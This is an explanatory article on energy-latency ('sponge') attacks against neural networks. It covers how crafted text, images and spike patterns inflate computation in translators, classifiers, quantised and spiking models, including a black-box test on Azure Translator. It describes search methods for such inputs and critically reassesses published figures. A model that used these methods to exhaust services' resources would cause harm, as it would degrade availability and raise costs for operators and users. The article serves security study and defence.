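# Energy and resource use as an attack surface: how sustainability and security are linked in computing

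## Why the energy a computer uses can be attacked

Two inputs of the same size can take very different amounts of energy to process. Language software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and every extra token adds computation. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "Athazagoraphobia", a sixteen-letter word that common English vocabularies split into four tokens. With one letter mistyped, as "Athazagoraphpbia", it becomes seven tokens.

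The typing error was accidental, but an adversary can look for such inputs on purpose. An energy-latency attack makes a system use more energy or take longer, usually without making its answer wrong. Shumailov and colleagues introduced the idea for neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, whose behaviour depends on many learned numerical parameters. They called their crafted inputs sponge examples. The field has since grown, and several surveys now cover it. Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Latency Attacks*, catalogue attacks on image, speech and language models. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, add driverless-car perception, shared servers and AI agents, while *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) covers only language models and the systems built on them.

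### Energy, power and latency

Energy use is a total, measured in joules, and power is the rate of that use, measured in watts (joules per second). Latency is the delay between a request and its response. A battery runs out when its stored energy is used up. A circuit breaker trips when machines draw too much power, which attacks on data-centre power supplies exploit. High latency keeps users waiting for a reply.

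Power, running time and total energy can move in different directions. An overheating processor slows its clock to cool down, which lowers its power. Shumailov and colleagues saw the job then take so much longer that the total energy went up.

The relation between them is short:

$$E = (P_{\text{static}} + P_{\text{dynamic}}) \times t$$

Circuits draw static power whenever they are on, busy or idle, and dynamic power when they switch to carry out computation. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a graphics processor (GPU) that keeps only 60% of its computing units busy. The GPU still draws static power for the whole run, and a good part of that energy is wasted.

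Both terms break down further. Static power is leakage current times voltage, and leakage rises as the chip heats up. Dynamic power is

$$P_{\text{dynamic}} = \alpha \times C \times V^2 \times f$$

where $C$ is the capacitance of the circuits, $V$ the supply voltage, $f$ the clock frequency and $\alpha$ the activity factor, roughly the share of the circuitry that is switching. An outsider who can only send inputs has no hold on the capacitance, which the manufacturer fixed. Shumailov and colleagues list four quantities that remain within reach: temperature, frequency, activity and time. The attacker affects temperature and frequency only indirectly, through the hardware's own power management. Activity and time are the direct targets, because both follow the number of arithmetic operations and memory accesses that an input causes. Memory accesses are by far the dearer of the two. For their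 simulated chip the same researchers assumed 1,950 picojoules to fetch one 32-bit value from main memory and 3.7 picojoules to multiply two numbers, a ratio of about 500.

Running a chip for longer increases the energy used by both static and dynamic power, while raising its activity increases only the dynamic part. Suppose a hypothetical chip draws 50 watts of static power and 150 watts of dynamic power, so a one-second job uses 200 joules. Raising the activity by a tenth increases this to 215 joules, while running the chip for ten seconds at the original activity increases it to 2,000. Activity is also limited by the number of circuits on the chip, whereas a job can run until something stops it. This is a large part of why attacks that lengthen a computation have produced much bigger increases in energy use than attacks that only increase its activity.

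### Availability

Computer security traditionally has three goals. Confidentiality means that information stays with those entitled to it, integrity means that nobody alters data or systems without authority, and availability means that a service is there when its users expect it. In *The Resurrecting Duckling*, a paper on small wireless devices, Stajano and Anderson (1999) found that denial of service needed to be re-examined for such devices. They discussed availability first, contrary to academic custom, because outside the military it is usually the property users care about most. They pointed out that secrecy is of little use in a device that has stopped working.

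Earlier research on attacking machine learning mostly targeted integrity, using images that fool a classifier, or confidentiality, using methods for finding out whose records a model had learned from. An energy-latency attack can leave the model's answer unchanged, so an operator who monitors only accuracy may see nothing wrong, as Gu and colleagues stress.

It also differs from the usual denial-of-service attack, in which a flood of traffic exhausts a network connection or a server. Operators defend against floods by counting requests and rejecting oversized ones. Neither filter catches this attack, because a single well-formed request of ordinary length can cause the excess work. Gu and colleagues therefore exclude floods and oversized inputs from the core mechanism, along with inputs that are naturally hard. The last exclusion is harder to apply on a live server than in a paper, because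 a sincere question about number theory may require as much work as a malicious one, and the operator cannot tell them apart by the amount of work alone.

A request that uses far more resources than usual does not always threaten availability. It may do no harm if the server has spare capacity or a time limit cuts the request off. Most experiments measure only the extra resources used inside the model, so a large increase reported in a paper's abstract is not by itself evidence of an outage.

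### The energy gap

The energy gap is the difference between the energy a system uses on average and the energy it uses on its worst input of the same size. If $E(x)$ is the energy that input $x$ costs, then for inputs of size $n$

$$\text{gap}(n) = \max_{|x|=n} E(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{|x|=n} E(x)$$

For most systems, the maximum energy use is theoretical because nobody can try every input. Gu and colleagues reserve the term "worst case" for a proven maximum and note that most studies have only found inputs that use a lot of energy. A measured gap is therefore usually a lower bound, and a more patient attacker might find a wider one.

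Energy use can vary widely even without an attacker. Chung and colleagues ran Qwen 3 32B, a language model that can work with or without a reasoning mode, on one GPU. It used 95 joules per response in ordinary conversation and 2,192 joules, or 23 times as much, on graduate-level science questions with the reasoning mode on. This is not an energy gap in the strict sense, because the inputs were not matched in size and the mode differed too. Energy use rose because the average response grew from 627 tokens to 7,035 and each token took about twice as much energy. The energy per token increased because long responses take up more memory, so fewer of them can share the GPU.

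Some of the gap exists because a language model has no fixed output length. The rest comes largely from engineering for the average case, and here it helps to work through an example with made-up numbers. Suppose a machine spends 10 joules on every input. It has no energy gap. Engineers then add a shortcut that finishes the easy inputs, nine out of ten, for 2 joules each. The average drops to

$$0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 10 = 2.8 \text{ joules}$$

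while the maximum stays at 10, so the gap has gone from zero to 7.2 joules. No input became more expensive. An attacker who finds inputs that miss the shortcut only brings back the old cost.

An attack that removes the energy saving harms an operator who has planned around it. An operator who expects 2.8 joules per request buys fewer machines or fits a smaller battery, and may lower the price. Shumailov and colleagues observe that cloud providers can charge per query instead of per unit of energy because they carefully model average efficiency. A provider that has set its price by the average loses money on every request that uses 10 joules. According to Gu and colleagues, the attacked system sometimes uses more energy than the version without shortcuts. This is presumably because checking whether a shortcut applies also uses energy.

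The pattern of attacking shortcuts is older than machine learning. Shumailov and colleagues compare it with Spectre, an attack on processors that save time by executing likely instructions in advance, though Spectre is used to extract secret data, not to drain energy. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues point out that engineers adopt many shortcuts to make AI more sustainable, yet these same designs may create the opening for an attack.

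### What the attacker knows

How much of the gap an attacker can exploit depends on what the attacker can see. Shumailov and colleagues assume an attacker who can submit inputs but cannot physically access or reconfigure the machine. They distinguish three positions such an attacker could be in.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and all its parameters, and can use a private copy to calculate how each change to an input will affect the amount of computation. Anyone can get this knowledge by downloading an openly published model, and it applies to every service that runs the model unaltered.

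The interactive black-box attacker cannot see inside the system but can send queries and measure how long the responses take or how much energy they use. The attacker searches by trial and error, sending many inputs, keeping the slowest, and varying them for the next round. No online service can fully hide its response time from customers. Network delay makes this measurement less precise, but Gu and colleagues cite attacks guided by timing alone. The original threat model is generous to the attacker because it sets no limit on the query rate, while most commercial services do.

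A blind attacker can neither inspect the target model nor measure its energy use. The attacker can only send inputs that made another model use a lot of energy and hope they do the same to the target. They often do, though the effect is weaker.

Gu and colleagues add a grey-box case, in which the attacker knows the architecture but not the exact parameters. They also rightly criticize most papers for reporting only how much extra work an attack causes the victim. That figure leaves out the attacker's effort. An attack that doubles the server's work after a week of searching is a different threat from one that does so on the first attempt.

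### Flat batteries and slow hash tables

Both halves of the idea, draining energy and finding the worst input, predate attacks on neural networks by many years.

The idea of attacking a device through its energy use comes from Stajano and Anderson. They used the example of a wireless thermometer that reports its reading to nearby devices and saves its battery by sleeping most of the time, switching on its receiver only occasionally. A malicious user can repeatedly make legitimate requests for the temperature just to keep it awake. They called this "sleep deprivation torture" and thought it much more powerful than overloading a processor, because a processor recovers when the requests stop, while a device with a drained battery stays dead after the attacker leaves. A device meant to serve strangers can't simply refuse their requests, so they proposed reserving a guaranteed share of its battery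 for its main job, such as an hourly report to the weather office, however many other requests arrive.

The thermometer's attacker needs many ordinary requests. Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, examined attacks in which the attacker also chooses the content. Their main target was the hash table, a common way of storing data. A small formula, the hash function, turns each item into a "bucket" number so that the program can go straight to the right place. If two items land in the same bucket, the program keeps them in a list and checks each new item for that bucket against everything already on the list.

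With 1,000 items well spread over the buckets, filling the table takes on the order of 1,000 steps. Now let all 1,000 land in one bucket. The second item needs one comparison, the third needs two, and the last needs 999, which makes

$$\frac{1000 \times 999}{2} = 499{,}500$$

comparisons. With 2,000 items the total is 1,999,000, so doubling the input quadruples the work. By accident this practically never happens. An attacker who knows the hash function can arrange it.

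Crosby and Wallach attacked two versions of the programming language Perl, which used different hash functions. They prepared about 90,000 short strings for each version. Perl 5.6.1 took 6,506 seconds to store the strings aimed at it and less than 2 seconds to store those aimed at version 5.8.0. The result was reversed on the newer version. Both sets had the same number of strings, all of the same length, so the slowdown came from how the strings matched each version's hash function. Finding the strings took about an hour of computing in advance, and storing them took the victim's computer nearly two hours. In a further test, crafted traffic cut the rate at which Bro, a program that watches networks for intruders, processed packets from about 1,200 per second to 24. An intruder could then launch a different attack while Bro was missing most of the traffic.

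These experiments measured processor time and lost packets, not joules, though by the formula above a processor that stays busy for longer uses more energy. They also came with a good remedy, universal hashing, in which the program picks its hash function at random when it starts, so the attacker cannot know which items will collide. The slowdown was modest. In a test with data too large for the processor's fast memory, a secure function handled 33 megabytes per second, against 50 for the crudest alternative. An equally efficient fix seems hard to find for a neural network, because the inputs that take a lot of computation depend on the same parameters that produce its answers, and nobody can simply draw new parameters at random.

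### Two claims

The literature that grew out of this work makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that an outsider can attack a system through the resources it uses. Testing this claim requires measuring how much extra energy, time or money a crafted input makes a system use, and finding out which systems are affected and what stops the attack.

A second claim is that environmental sustainability is a security matter because a computer's energy use can be attacked. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues lean towards this view when they warn that increases too small to notice can add up to substantial economic and environmental damage. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that limiting worst-case energy use could also reduce a model's carbon footprint when nobody is attacking it. The inference is doubtful, because an attack that delays a car's vision system by a second may be lethal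 yet use hardly any electricity, and a data centre can waste a great deal of electricity without being attacked.

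## Sponge examples: inputs crafted to cost more to process

Shumailov and colleagues, from Cambridge, Toronto and the Vector Institute, tested sponge examples in a paper they posted in June 2020, revised in May 2021, and presented at the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy. The abstract reports a 30-fold rise in energy and latency, but that figure applies to language models, mainly those used for translation. For image classifiers, the rise was 1 to 3%. Recent work still cites the 30-fold figure, including *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), a paper on networks that compute with brief pulses.

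The two results differ because the two kinds of network process inputs differently. The team had two hypotheses about why inputs of equal size might take different amounts of energy to process. The first was that the amount of computation varies, as it does in language models. The second was that some inputs produce more zeros inside the network, which lets the hardware skip more work. The team tried to exploit this second effect with images.

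### From spelling to computing time

A language model cannot store every possible word, so its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, has a list of common words and fragments and builds all other words from the fragments. Ordinary text takes little computation to process because most of its words are on the list. A typing error can increase the number of tokens, and an adversary can increase it further by putting punctuation between letters, which stops the tokenizer from joining them into longer fragments. Shumailov and colleagues give an example in which sixteen characters become sixteen tokens, while the correctly spelled "Athazagoraphobia" becomes four.

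Going from four tokens to sixteen is a fourfold increase, which is well short of thirty. The rest has to come from the output. A translation model of the kind they tested works in a loop:

1. The tokenizer cuts the sentence into tokens, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding.
2. The model predicts one token of the translation, using all the input tokens and whatever it has translated so far.
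3. It adds that token to the translation and repeats step 2, until the token it predicts is the one that marks the end of a sentence.

The loop has no built-in limit on the number of passes. A translation model trained on real sentences has learned where they end, but it may run for many passes before stopping when given a string unlike its training data.

The paper gives the cost of the loop as growing with a product of four sizes:

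$$\text{work} \propto l_{\text{tin}} \times l_{\text{ein}} \times l_{\text{tout}} \times l_{\text{eout}}$$

Here $l_{\text{tin}}$ and $l_{\text{tout}}$ are the numbers of input and output tokens, and $l_{\text{ein}}$ and $l_{\text{eout}}$ are the sizes of the embeddings. The embedding sizes are normally fixed in a finished model, so the attacker works by changing the two token counts. If a sixteen-character word makes four tokens and its translation also has four, the product of the counts is 16. If the attacker's sixteen characters make sixteen tokens in and sixteen out, the product is 256. The text is the same length, but each token count is four times as large, so the formula gives sixteen times as much work. This is why the paper calls the growth quadratic. In practice, much of the work on each token doesn't depend on the number of other tokens, so for short texts the work should grow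 more slowly than the formula suggests.

### How the search works

A letter can't be changed slightly, as a pixel's brightness can, so the worst string can't be found by the usual method of following a gradient (calculating which small change would increase energy use or processing time fastest). Shumailov and colleagues instead used a genetic algorithm, a search loosely modelled on selective breeding. It starts with a pool of random strings, typically 1,000. The program measures how much energy or time the model needs to process each string, keeps the tenth that use the most, joins the left half of one survivor to the right half of another, changes some parts at random, and repeats.

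The program needed no information about tokenizers. Backslashes began to appear between the letters of the surviving strings because strings with backslashes took more work to process. Most searches levelled off within 100 rounds, and running them past 1,000 rounds added little.

In the white-box setting, the program scores each string by its estimated number of operations, and in the black-box setting by measured energy or response time. The team compared all three measures on an English-to-French translator, and searching with any one of them raised all three. Response time was the noisiest measure because it depends on the state of the hardware at that moment, but an attacker who could measure only time still found strings that took more energy to process.

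The program scores inputs only by the resources needed to process them. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* describes sponge examples as preserving the predicted class, which is a reasonable aim for an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed, but the original method does not select for this. Most of the strings it finds are gibberish, so they have no correct translation to preserve.

### What the strings cost

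The table shows results from the white-box search. Shumailov and colleagues measured the energy on a GeForce 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. The first three tasks use RoBERTa, a model that classifies text but does not generate it. The task in CoLA is to determine whether a sentence is grammatical, in MNLI whether one statement follows from another, and in WSC what a pronoun refers to. The other tasks are translation.

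| Task | Input size | Ordinary text | Random text | Sponge example | Rise in time (sponge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 50 | 3.4 J | 6.3 J (1.86×) | 7.0 J (2.06×) | 1.27× |
| MNLI | 50 | 3.3 J | 6.4 J (1.95×) | 7.1 J (2.16×) | 1.30× |
| WSC | 50 | 6.0 J | 81.0 J (13.50×) | 159.9 J (26.64×) | 20.56× |
| English–French (WMT14) | 15 | 9.5 J | 25.8 J (2.72×) | 41.0 J (4.32×) | 3.89× |
| English–German (WMT16) | 15 | 8.6 J | 13.3 J (1.55×) | 238.7 J (27.84×) | 24.18× |
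| English–German (WMT18) | 15 | 28.4 J | 38.5 J (1.36×) | 874.9 J (30.81×) | 26.49× |
| English–Russian (WMT19) | 15 | 33.2 J | 91.5 J (2.76×) | 876.9 J (26.43×) | 22.85× |

The abstract says the 30-fold rise occurs "frequently", which overstates the results. The team reported thirteen comparisons on the graphics card, including those with shorter inputs for the first three tasks. One reached 30-fold, three more exceeded 25-fold, and all six for CoLA and MNLI stayed below 2.2-fold.

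Random text raised the WMT18 translator's energy use by a factor of 1.36. Random letters break into many tokens, so this figure shows roughly how much energy a longer input adds by itself. The search then found strings that used 23 times as much energy as the random ones, and most of that increase must come from much longer translations. On CoLA and MNLI, where there is no output to lengthen, the search barely improved on random text. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that random noise can serve as a crude attack that needs no search. They compare it to barrage jamming, the military practice of drowning a radio band in noise.

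Dividing energy by time gives the power, and this tells us where the extra joules went. The WMT18 translator took 0.27 seconds over ordinary text and 7.25 seconds over the sponge example:

$$\frac{28.4 \text{ J}}{0.27 \text{ s}} \approx 105 \text{ W} \qquad \frac{874.9 \text{ J}}{7.25 \text{ s}} \approx 121 \text{ W}$$

The card drew slightly more power and ran for far longer. At the original 105 watts, a run of 7.25 seconds would have used about 762 joules, so the longer run accounts for roughly 87% of the increase. (The paper labels the time column in milliseconds, which must be a mistake, because 875 joules in 7.25 milliseconds would be 120 kilowatts, from a card with a limit of 250 watts.) The two-fold rises look different. On CoLA, energy doubled while time grew by only 27%, so power rose by about 60%. Presumably the short sentences had left much of the card idle, and the extra tokens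 used that spare capacity.

The team also ran the strings through a simulated chip. On the WMT18 translator, ordinary sentences used 1,624 millijoules, give or take 353, while sponge examples used 49,618, give or take 0.02. The sponge results for the WMT16 and WMT19 translators were just as uniform and at nearly the same level, but the French translator, on which the attack had much less effect, did not show this pattern. Such uniformity is hard to explain unless the German and Russian translations all stopped at the same point, probably a maximum length set in the software. If so, the 30-fold figure partly reflects that limit, and a higher limit would have given a larger number.

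The paper doesn't separately explain the 27-fold rise on WSC, which can't come from a runaway translation because RoBERTa doesn't generate text. WSC is the only task with a large effect at several input sizes, which allows a rough test of the quadratic claim. When the input size rose from 15 to 50, a factor of 3.3, the sponge energy rose from 38.1 to 159.9 joules, a factor of 4.2. Energy grew faster than input length, as claimed, but quadratic growth would have raised it by a factor of 11.

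Other multiples have been published for the same work. The abstract of the first version gave Shumailov and colleagues' result as 10 to 200 times. A post on Light Blue Touchpaper, the Cambridge security group's blog, gave the slowdown of language models as more than 100 times. The revised paper has 26 in its running text but 30.81 in its table. The WMT16 translator has two values, 27.8 in one table and 40.9 in another, mainly because the energy measured for ordinary text was 8.6 joules in one case and 6.4 in the other. The ratio is sensitive to small differences in this baseline because the baseline itself is so small.

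Several times, the load also heated the card past the temperature at which it slows itself down, and sometimes the card's driver software crashed. Schneier on Security's *Attacking the Performance of Machine Learning Systems* (2022) describes hardware that would shut down from overheating, which is more than the paper reports.

### Reusing a string on another target

To see what a blind attacker could achieve, Shumailov and colleagues took sponge examples made for the WMT16 English–German translator and ran them elsewhere.

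Changing the hardware made little difference. With the same translator, the strings multiplied energy use by 41 on the graphics card, 34 on an ordinary processor and 36 on the simulated chip. This is to be expected, since an overlong translation means extra work on any machine.

Changing the model made a large difference. On the graphics card, the same strings multiplied the French translator's energy use by 2.8, the WMT18 German translator's by 1.75 and the Russian translator's by 2.7. These are significant increases over ordinary text, as the paper says, but random strings had already multiplied energy use by 2.7, 1.4 and 2.8 on the same three translators. The two sets of figures come from separate runs, so small differences between them mean little, and on this evidence a blind attacker gains almost nothing from the search. The broken-up spelling carries over to another model, but random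 typing produces it too. The runaway output seems specific to the model on which the search found it.

### Images

An attacker has far fewer ways to increase the processing an image classifier does. The software crops or scales every picture to one fixed size, and the network runs through its layers once, with no loop to prolong. But activation sparsity, the share of zeros among the network's internal values, can vary. Many vision networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Since anything multiplied by zero is zero, some specialised chips skip those multiplications and compress the zeros in memory. On these chips, a picture that produces fewer zeros needs more computation and memory.

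Pixels can change by small amounts, so here the gradient is available. Besides the genetic algorithm, Shumailov and colleagues used a standard optimisation method, L-BFGS, to minimise

$$-\sum_{a_l \in A} \lVert a_l \rVert_2$$

where $a_l$ stands for all the values in layer $l$ and $A$ for the set of layers. The double bars measure the overall size of a layer's values. Because of the minus sign, minimising the expression makes the values as large as possible in all the layers at once, which leaves fewer of them at zero.

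The team tested seven networks, all trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The energy figures come from the simulated chip because the differences were too small to see on a graphics card, where readings varied by more than 15% as the card heated and cooled. ResNet-18, a small classifier, used 51.7 millijoules on a natural photograph and 53.4 on a sponge image, an increase of 3%. On an ordinary processor, the team detected a 1.5% increase for another network, MobileNet, but needed 100 to 300 measurements of each kind of image to be sure of it.

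Better optimisation could not have raised energy use much further. ResNet-18 used 87% as much energy with zero-skipping as without it, so an image that produced no zeros would have raised its energy use by about 15%. The sponge images achieved roughly a fifth of that increase. In DenseNet-161, where skipping saves more, they achieved about a twentieth of the possible increase. Shumailov and colleagues state in their conference slides that they fully cancelled the benefit of acceleration for some vision tasks, but their published figures show nothing close to that.

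Unlike random text, which takes more energy to process than ordinary text, random pixels take less energy than a photograph because they contain little that the network's pattern detectors respond to. Some photographs naturally take more energy than others, and in ResNet-18, photographs of greenhouses and howler monkeys produced the densest activity. An attacker could send ordinary pictures from the categories that take more energy without raising suspicion, though this would increase energy use very little.

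Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, independently reproduced both image attacks, coming on average within 0.04 of the original share of non-zero values. They found that the attacks succeed because sponge images are mostly flat areas of a single colour. A pattern detector responds only weakly to a flat area, so its outputs cluster close to zero. The network then rescales and shifts them, more often upwards than downwards, and a tight cluster can end up entirely above zero, where ReLU does not change it. Using this finding, they produced equally dense images in a fraction of the time by drawing pixels from a very narrow range of brightness. Attacks on sparsity developed after the originals also use other methods, such as tampering with the model during training, as Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) did in *Energy-Latency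 Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*.

### The test on Microsoft's translator

After these experiments on machines they controlled, Shumailov and colleagues tested whether a commercial service was vulnerable. They chose Microsoft's Azure Translator and knew nothing about its internals. They limited texts to 50 characters and used response time to guide the genetic search, with a pool of 500 strings over 50 rounds. They ran the search four times, sending requests one after another. Ordinary text took 1 millisecond on average, and the slowest strings took up to 6 seconds, the 6,000-fold slowdown reported in the abstract. All four runs found strings that took far longer than normal. Some of the translations were thousands of characters long, and Azure gave them confidence scores above 0.9.

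The 6-second measurement is more convincing than the 1-millisecond one. On the team's own graphics card, a translator needed between 90 and 310 milliseconds for ordinary text less than a third as long. Microsoft's hardware may have been much faster, but a millisecond is very little time to receive a request, translate it and reply. Azure may instead have returned a stored translation. The team suspected that it kept earlier translations, because strings that were slow the first time came back almost at once when sent again. If a fresh translation took something like 100 milliseconds, the slowdown was about 60-fold. The output length suggests a similar scale, since going from 50 characters to, say, 5,000 is a hundredfold increase, and time had grown roughly in step with energy and output in the laboratory. The vulnerability was real, because the service took seconds to translate a line of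 text, but the size of the slowdown is much less certain than the headline figure suggests.

Nobody measured Azure's energy use. The paper infers that it probably also rose by a factor in the thousands, because time and energy were correlated in the laboratory. Every doubt about the baseline applies to this inference too. The inference also assumes that Azure's machines were computing for the whole 6 seconds, although part of a response time can be spent waiting.

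This kind of experiment uses someone else's electricity and could slow the service for other customers. The team paid for their roughly 200,000 requests and sent them at night in the data centre's time zone, when cooling is easier. They kept inputs to 50 characters, although Azure accepted 10,000. Afterwards they notified Microsoft and shared a draft of the paper with the Azure team. They and Microsoft then had sponge examples added to the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a new public catalogue of attacks on machine learning. Microsoft and the research organization MITRE had released the catalogue in October 2020 with contributions from eleven organizations, according to Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020).

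### Conditions of the experiments

Shumailov and colleagues point out that a limit on requests does little against an attacker who already has a slow string. It would, however, have made the search for one on Azure much slower, because a single run took 500 strings through 50 rounds, or about 25,000 requests. Caching is another obstacle, because a string that the service has already translated may need no computation the second time. An attacker who can download the model avoids both obstacles during the search. The researchers propose cutting off any request that exceeds a set amount of time or energy, which works no matter how the attacker found the string.

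For simplicity, the team measured only one request at a time, which it calls only a starting point. A commercial server usually processes many requests together, where a translation that runs for 7 seconds may delay the others or just fill a slot that would otherwise have been empty.

The graphics card dates from 2017, and the simulated chip relied on energy values published in 2014 for a manufacturing process that was already old. The language models were translation-only systems from 2018 and 2019. The mechanism still applies to current language models, because broken-up spelling still produces extra tokens and the models still generate text in a loop, but the reported multiples need to be measured again. Most of the text inputs were also very short. The team expected longer inputs to have a stronger effect, which is plausible for a loop whose computation grows faster than its length, but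 they did not test inputs beyond 50 characters.

*Sponge Examples: Energy-Latency Attacks on Neural Networks* says its measurements are hard to reproduce because they depend on the hardware and even on the weather outside. In some of its black-box experiments, two servers with similar configurations differed in energy and latency by up to a factor of 10.

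## Attacks on the shortcuts that save energy in neural networks

The attacks on image classifiers raised energy use by only 1 to 3%, partly because zero-skipping had been saving little energy anyway. Some other shortcuts in neural networks save much more. An attack on a shortcut usually just undoes the saving, so the size of the saving gives a rough idea of the possible damage. The evidence is uneven because most researchers timed the computation or counted operations instead of measuring energy.

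### Skipping zeros

Müller and Quiring's explanation of why flat, single-coloured images defeat zero-skipping depends on batch normalisation, the step that rescales and shifts each pattern detector's output before it reaches ReLU:

$$\text{bn}(x) = \gamma \, \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{v + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $v$ are the running mean and variance of that detector's outputs during training, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. All of them stay fixed after training. Setting the formula to zero therefore gives each detector a permanent threshold (when $\gamma$ is positive):

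$$\theta = \mu - \frac{\beta \sqrt{v + \epsilon}}{\gamma}$$

ReLU keeps every $x$ above a threshold $\theta$ and turns the rest into zeros. Müller and Quiring found more negative thresholds than positive ones in common networks. With a threshold of −0.1, for example, a flat image might produce outputs between −0.05 and 0.05, and ReLU would keep them all. A photograph full of edges might produce outputs spread evenly between −2 and 2, and nearly half of those would become zeros.

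For an average photograph, 59% of the values in ResNet-18 were non-zero after ReLU. The original gradient-based attack raised this to 67%, taking 27 minutes per image, and Müller and Quiring's nearly uniform images raised it to 71%. They inferred that energy use would rise too, but did not measure it. If energy use rises in proportion to the non-zero values, as the earlier simulation of ResNet-18 would suggest, their images add about 5%. They argue that a much stronger attack would be difficult because different detectors respond to different patterns, so no single image can suit all of them, and because the input has less influence on deeper layers.

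Some cameras mostly capture images with little variation. Müller and Quiring give the examples of underwater scenes and pictures with a lot of sky. A network would do extra work on such images even without an attacker. When they briefly retrained ResNet-18 on such photographs, sparsity on similar photographs rose by 4.5%.

Some consumer products have hardware that skips zero activations, and Müller and Quiring cite a Samsung design for its flagship phones. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU, instead speeds up computation when half of a network's *weights* are zero, and inputs cannot change the weights. Many newer networks also use activation functions that rarely output an exact zero, so there is little to skip. In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) tried the sparsity attack on YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, but it failed because most of YOLO's activations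 were already non-zero. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024), a paper on defending object detectors, gives the same reason why sponge examples have only a weak effect on vision models in general.

### Calculating with fewer bits

Quantisation stores a network's numbers with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 16, which saves memory and makes multiplication cheaper. Most methods fix the precision in advance, so the input has no influence on it. LLM.int8(), a method that Hugging Face built into its widely used software library, decides while the network is running:

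1. It searches each column of a layer's input for outliers, which are values larger than 6 in either direction.
2. It multiplies every column that contains an outlier in 16 bits, and all the other columns in 8 bits.
3. It converts the 8-bit results back to 16 bits and adds the two parts together.

A single outlier in a column makes the network process the whole column without the energy-saving shortcut. *QuantAttack* (Baras, Zolfi and colleagues, 2023) altered images slightly to put outliers in as many columns as possible, by pushing the four largest values in each column towards 70. The attack's objective also penalised any change in the network's class scores, and the network kept its original answer for 90% of the altered images.

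They tested the attack on ViT, an image classifier, using a GeForce RTX 3090 graphics card. The altered images caused 17 times as many 16-bit multiplications as the originals and raised energy use by 7%, processing time by 9% and memory use by 17%. The energy figure comes from Nvidia's monitoring software on a real card, which makes it stronger evidence than most in this field. But the absolute values can't be right for a single image, because the paper gives about 300 joules for a 20-millisecond computation, which would mean a power of 15 kilowatts. Perhaps the total covers many repetitions, in which case the percentage still holds.

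The difference between 17-fold and 7% shows that an operation count can be a very misleading guide to energy use. The altered images produced extra outliers only in the last three of the network's twelve blocks, and much of the graphics card's work did not depend on whether a column was in 16 bits. When Baras and colleagues dropped the requirement that the change to the images be hard to see, energy use still rose by only 12%.

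An altered image can also affect how a server processes other people's images. Servers often stack several images into one matrix, and an outlier from any of them moves the whole column to 16 bits. One altered image raised memory use by 11.7% in a batch of two but only 3.5% in a batch of sixteen, probably because the ordinary images in the larger batch already had outliers in many of the same columns. The attacker needs to know the model. Images made for ViT barely affected DeiT, a closely related classifier, unless Baras and colleagues optimised them on both models at once.

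### Computing only when there is a spike

Spiking networks take the idea behind zero-skipping much further. Their units communicate by brief pulses, called spikes, and a unit that stays silent causes almost no work. When a unit does spike, the chip performs one "synaptic operation" for each unit that receives the spike. The energy for one input is then roughly

$$E \approx e \times \sum_{n} (\text{receivers of unit } n) \times (\text{spikes from unit } n)$$

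where $e$ is the energy per operation. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* takes $e$ to be 23.6 picojoules, the published figure for the first version of Intel's Loihi, a chip designed for such networks.

Raptis and Stratigopoulos tried two attacks on three networks, which recognised handwritten digits, spoken digits and hand gestures. In one, they computed a separate change for each input. This multiplied the number of operations by 1.5 to 2.6, and the network gave the same answer as before at least 98% of the time. For the gesture network, the estimated energy rose from 9 to 22 millijoules per input. However, finding the change for one gesture took about four minutes on an A100 GPU. If the GPU draws 250 watts, the attacker would use about 60,000 joules to make the victim use an extra 0.013 joules.

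The other attack is far cheaper to run. The researchers spent about a minute computing one fixed pattern, and then applied it to every input. Operations rose by 9 to 24%. The gesture network had the smallest increase in percentage terms, equal to 808 microjoules per input. At one gesture per second, that comes to

$$808 \times 10^{-6} \text{ J} \times 86{,}400 \approx 70 \text{ J per day}$$

By the same estimate, the network uses 776 joules a day without an attack, so an AA battery holding about 14,000 joules would last roughly 18 days. The attack would shorten that to roughly 16.5 days.

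Both daily figures are calculated from operation counts, since nobody ran the attack on a Loihi chip. They exclude static power and the energy needed to update each unit's internal state. A device uses much of that energy with or without an attack, so the percentage increase for the whole chip would be smaller than 9%. The fixed pattern also changed the network's answer for 11% of gestures and 27% of spoken digits, which makes the attack easier to notice.

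It is also unclear how an attacker would deliver the pattern. The researchers suggest a stuck pixel, a fixed light in the camera's view or a compromised sensor driver, but they tested only a digital pattern. The pattern is timed to particular milliseconds of a 1.45-second recording, so a lamp would have to flicker at those moments, in step with the start of each recording. A compromised driver could reproduce the pattern exactly, but an attacker with that much control could just stop the device from sleeping. In 2026, spiking hardware is still used far less than ordinary processors and GPUs.

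### Leaving the network early

A typical image classifier runs every picture through all its layers, although the early layers are often enough to classify an easy one. A multi-exit network has small classifiers attached to intermediate layers. If one of them is confident enough, the network returns that classifier's answer and skips the remaining layers.

Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, looked for changes to an image that keep it in the network until the last exit. Ordinary adversarial images, which aim to cause a wrong answer, did not do this, and often made the network stop earlier because it became confident of the wrong answer. Hong and colleagues' method instead pushes the output of every exit towards a uniform distribution, in which all classes are equally likely. An exit with a uniform output has the lowest possible confidence, so the network carries on.

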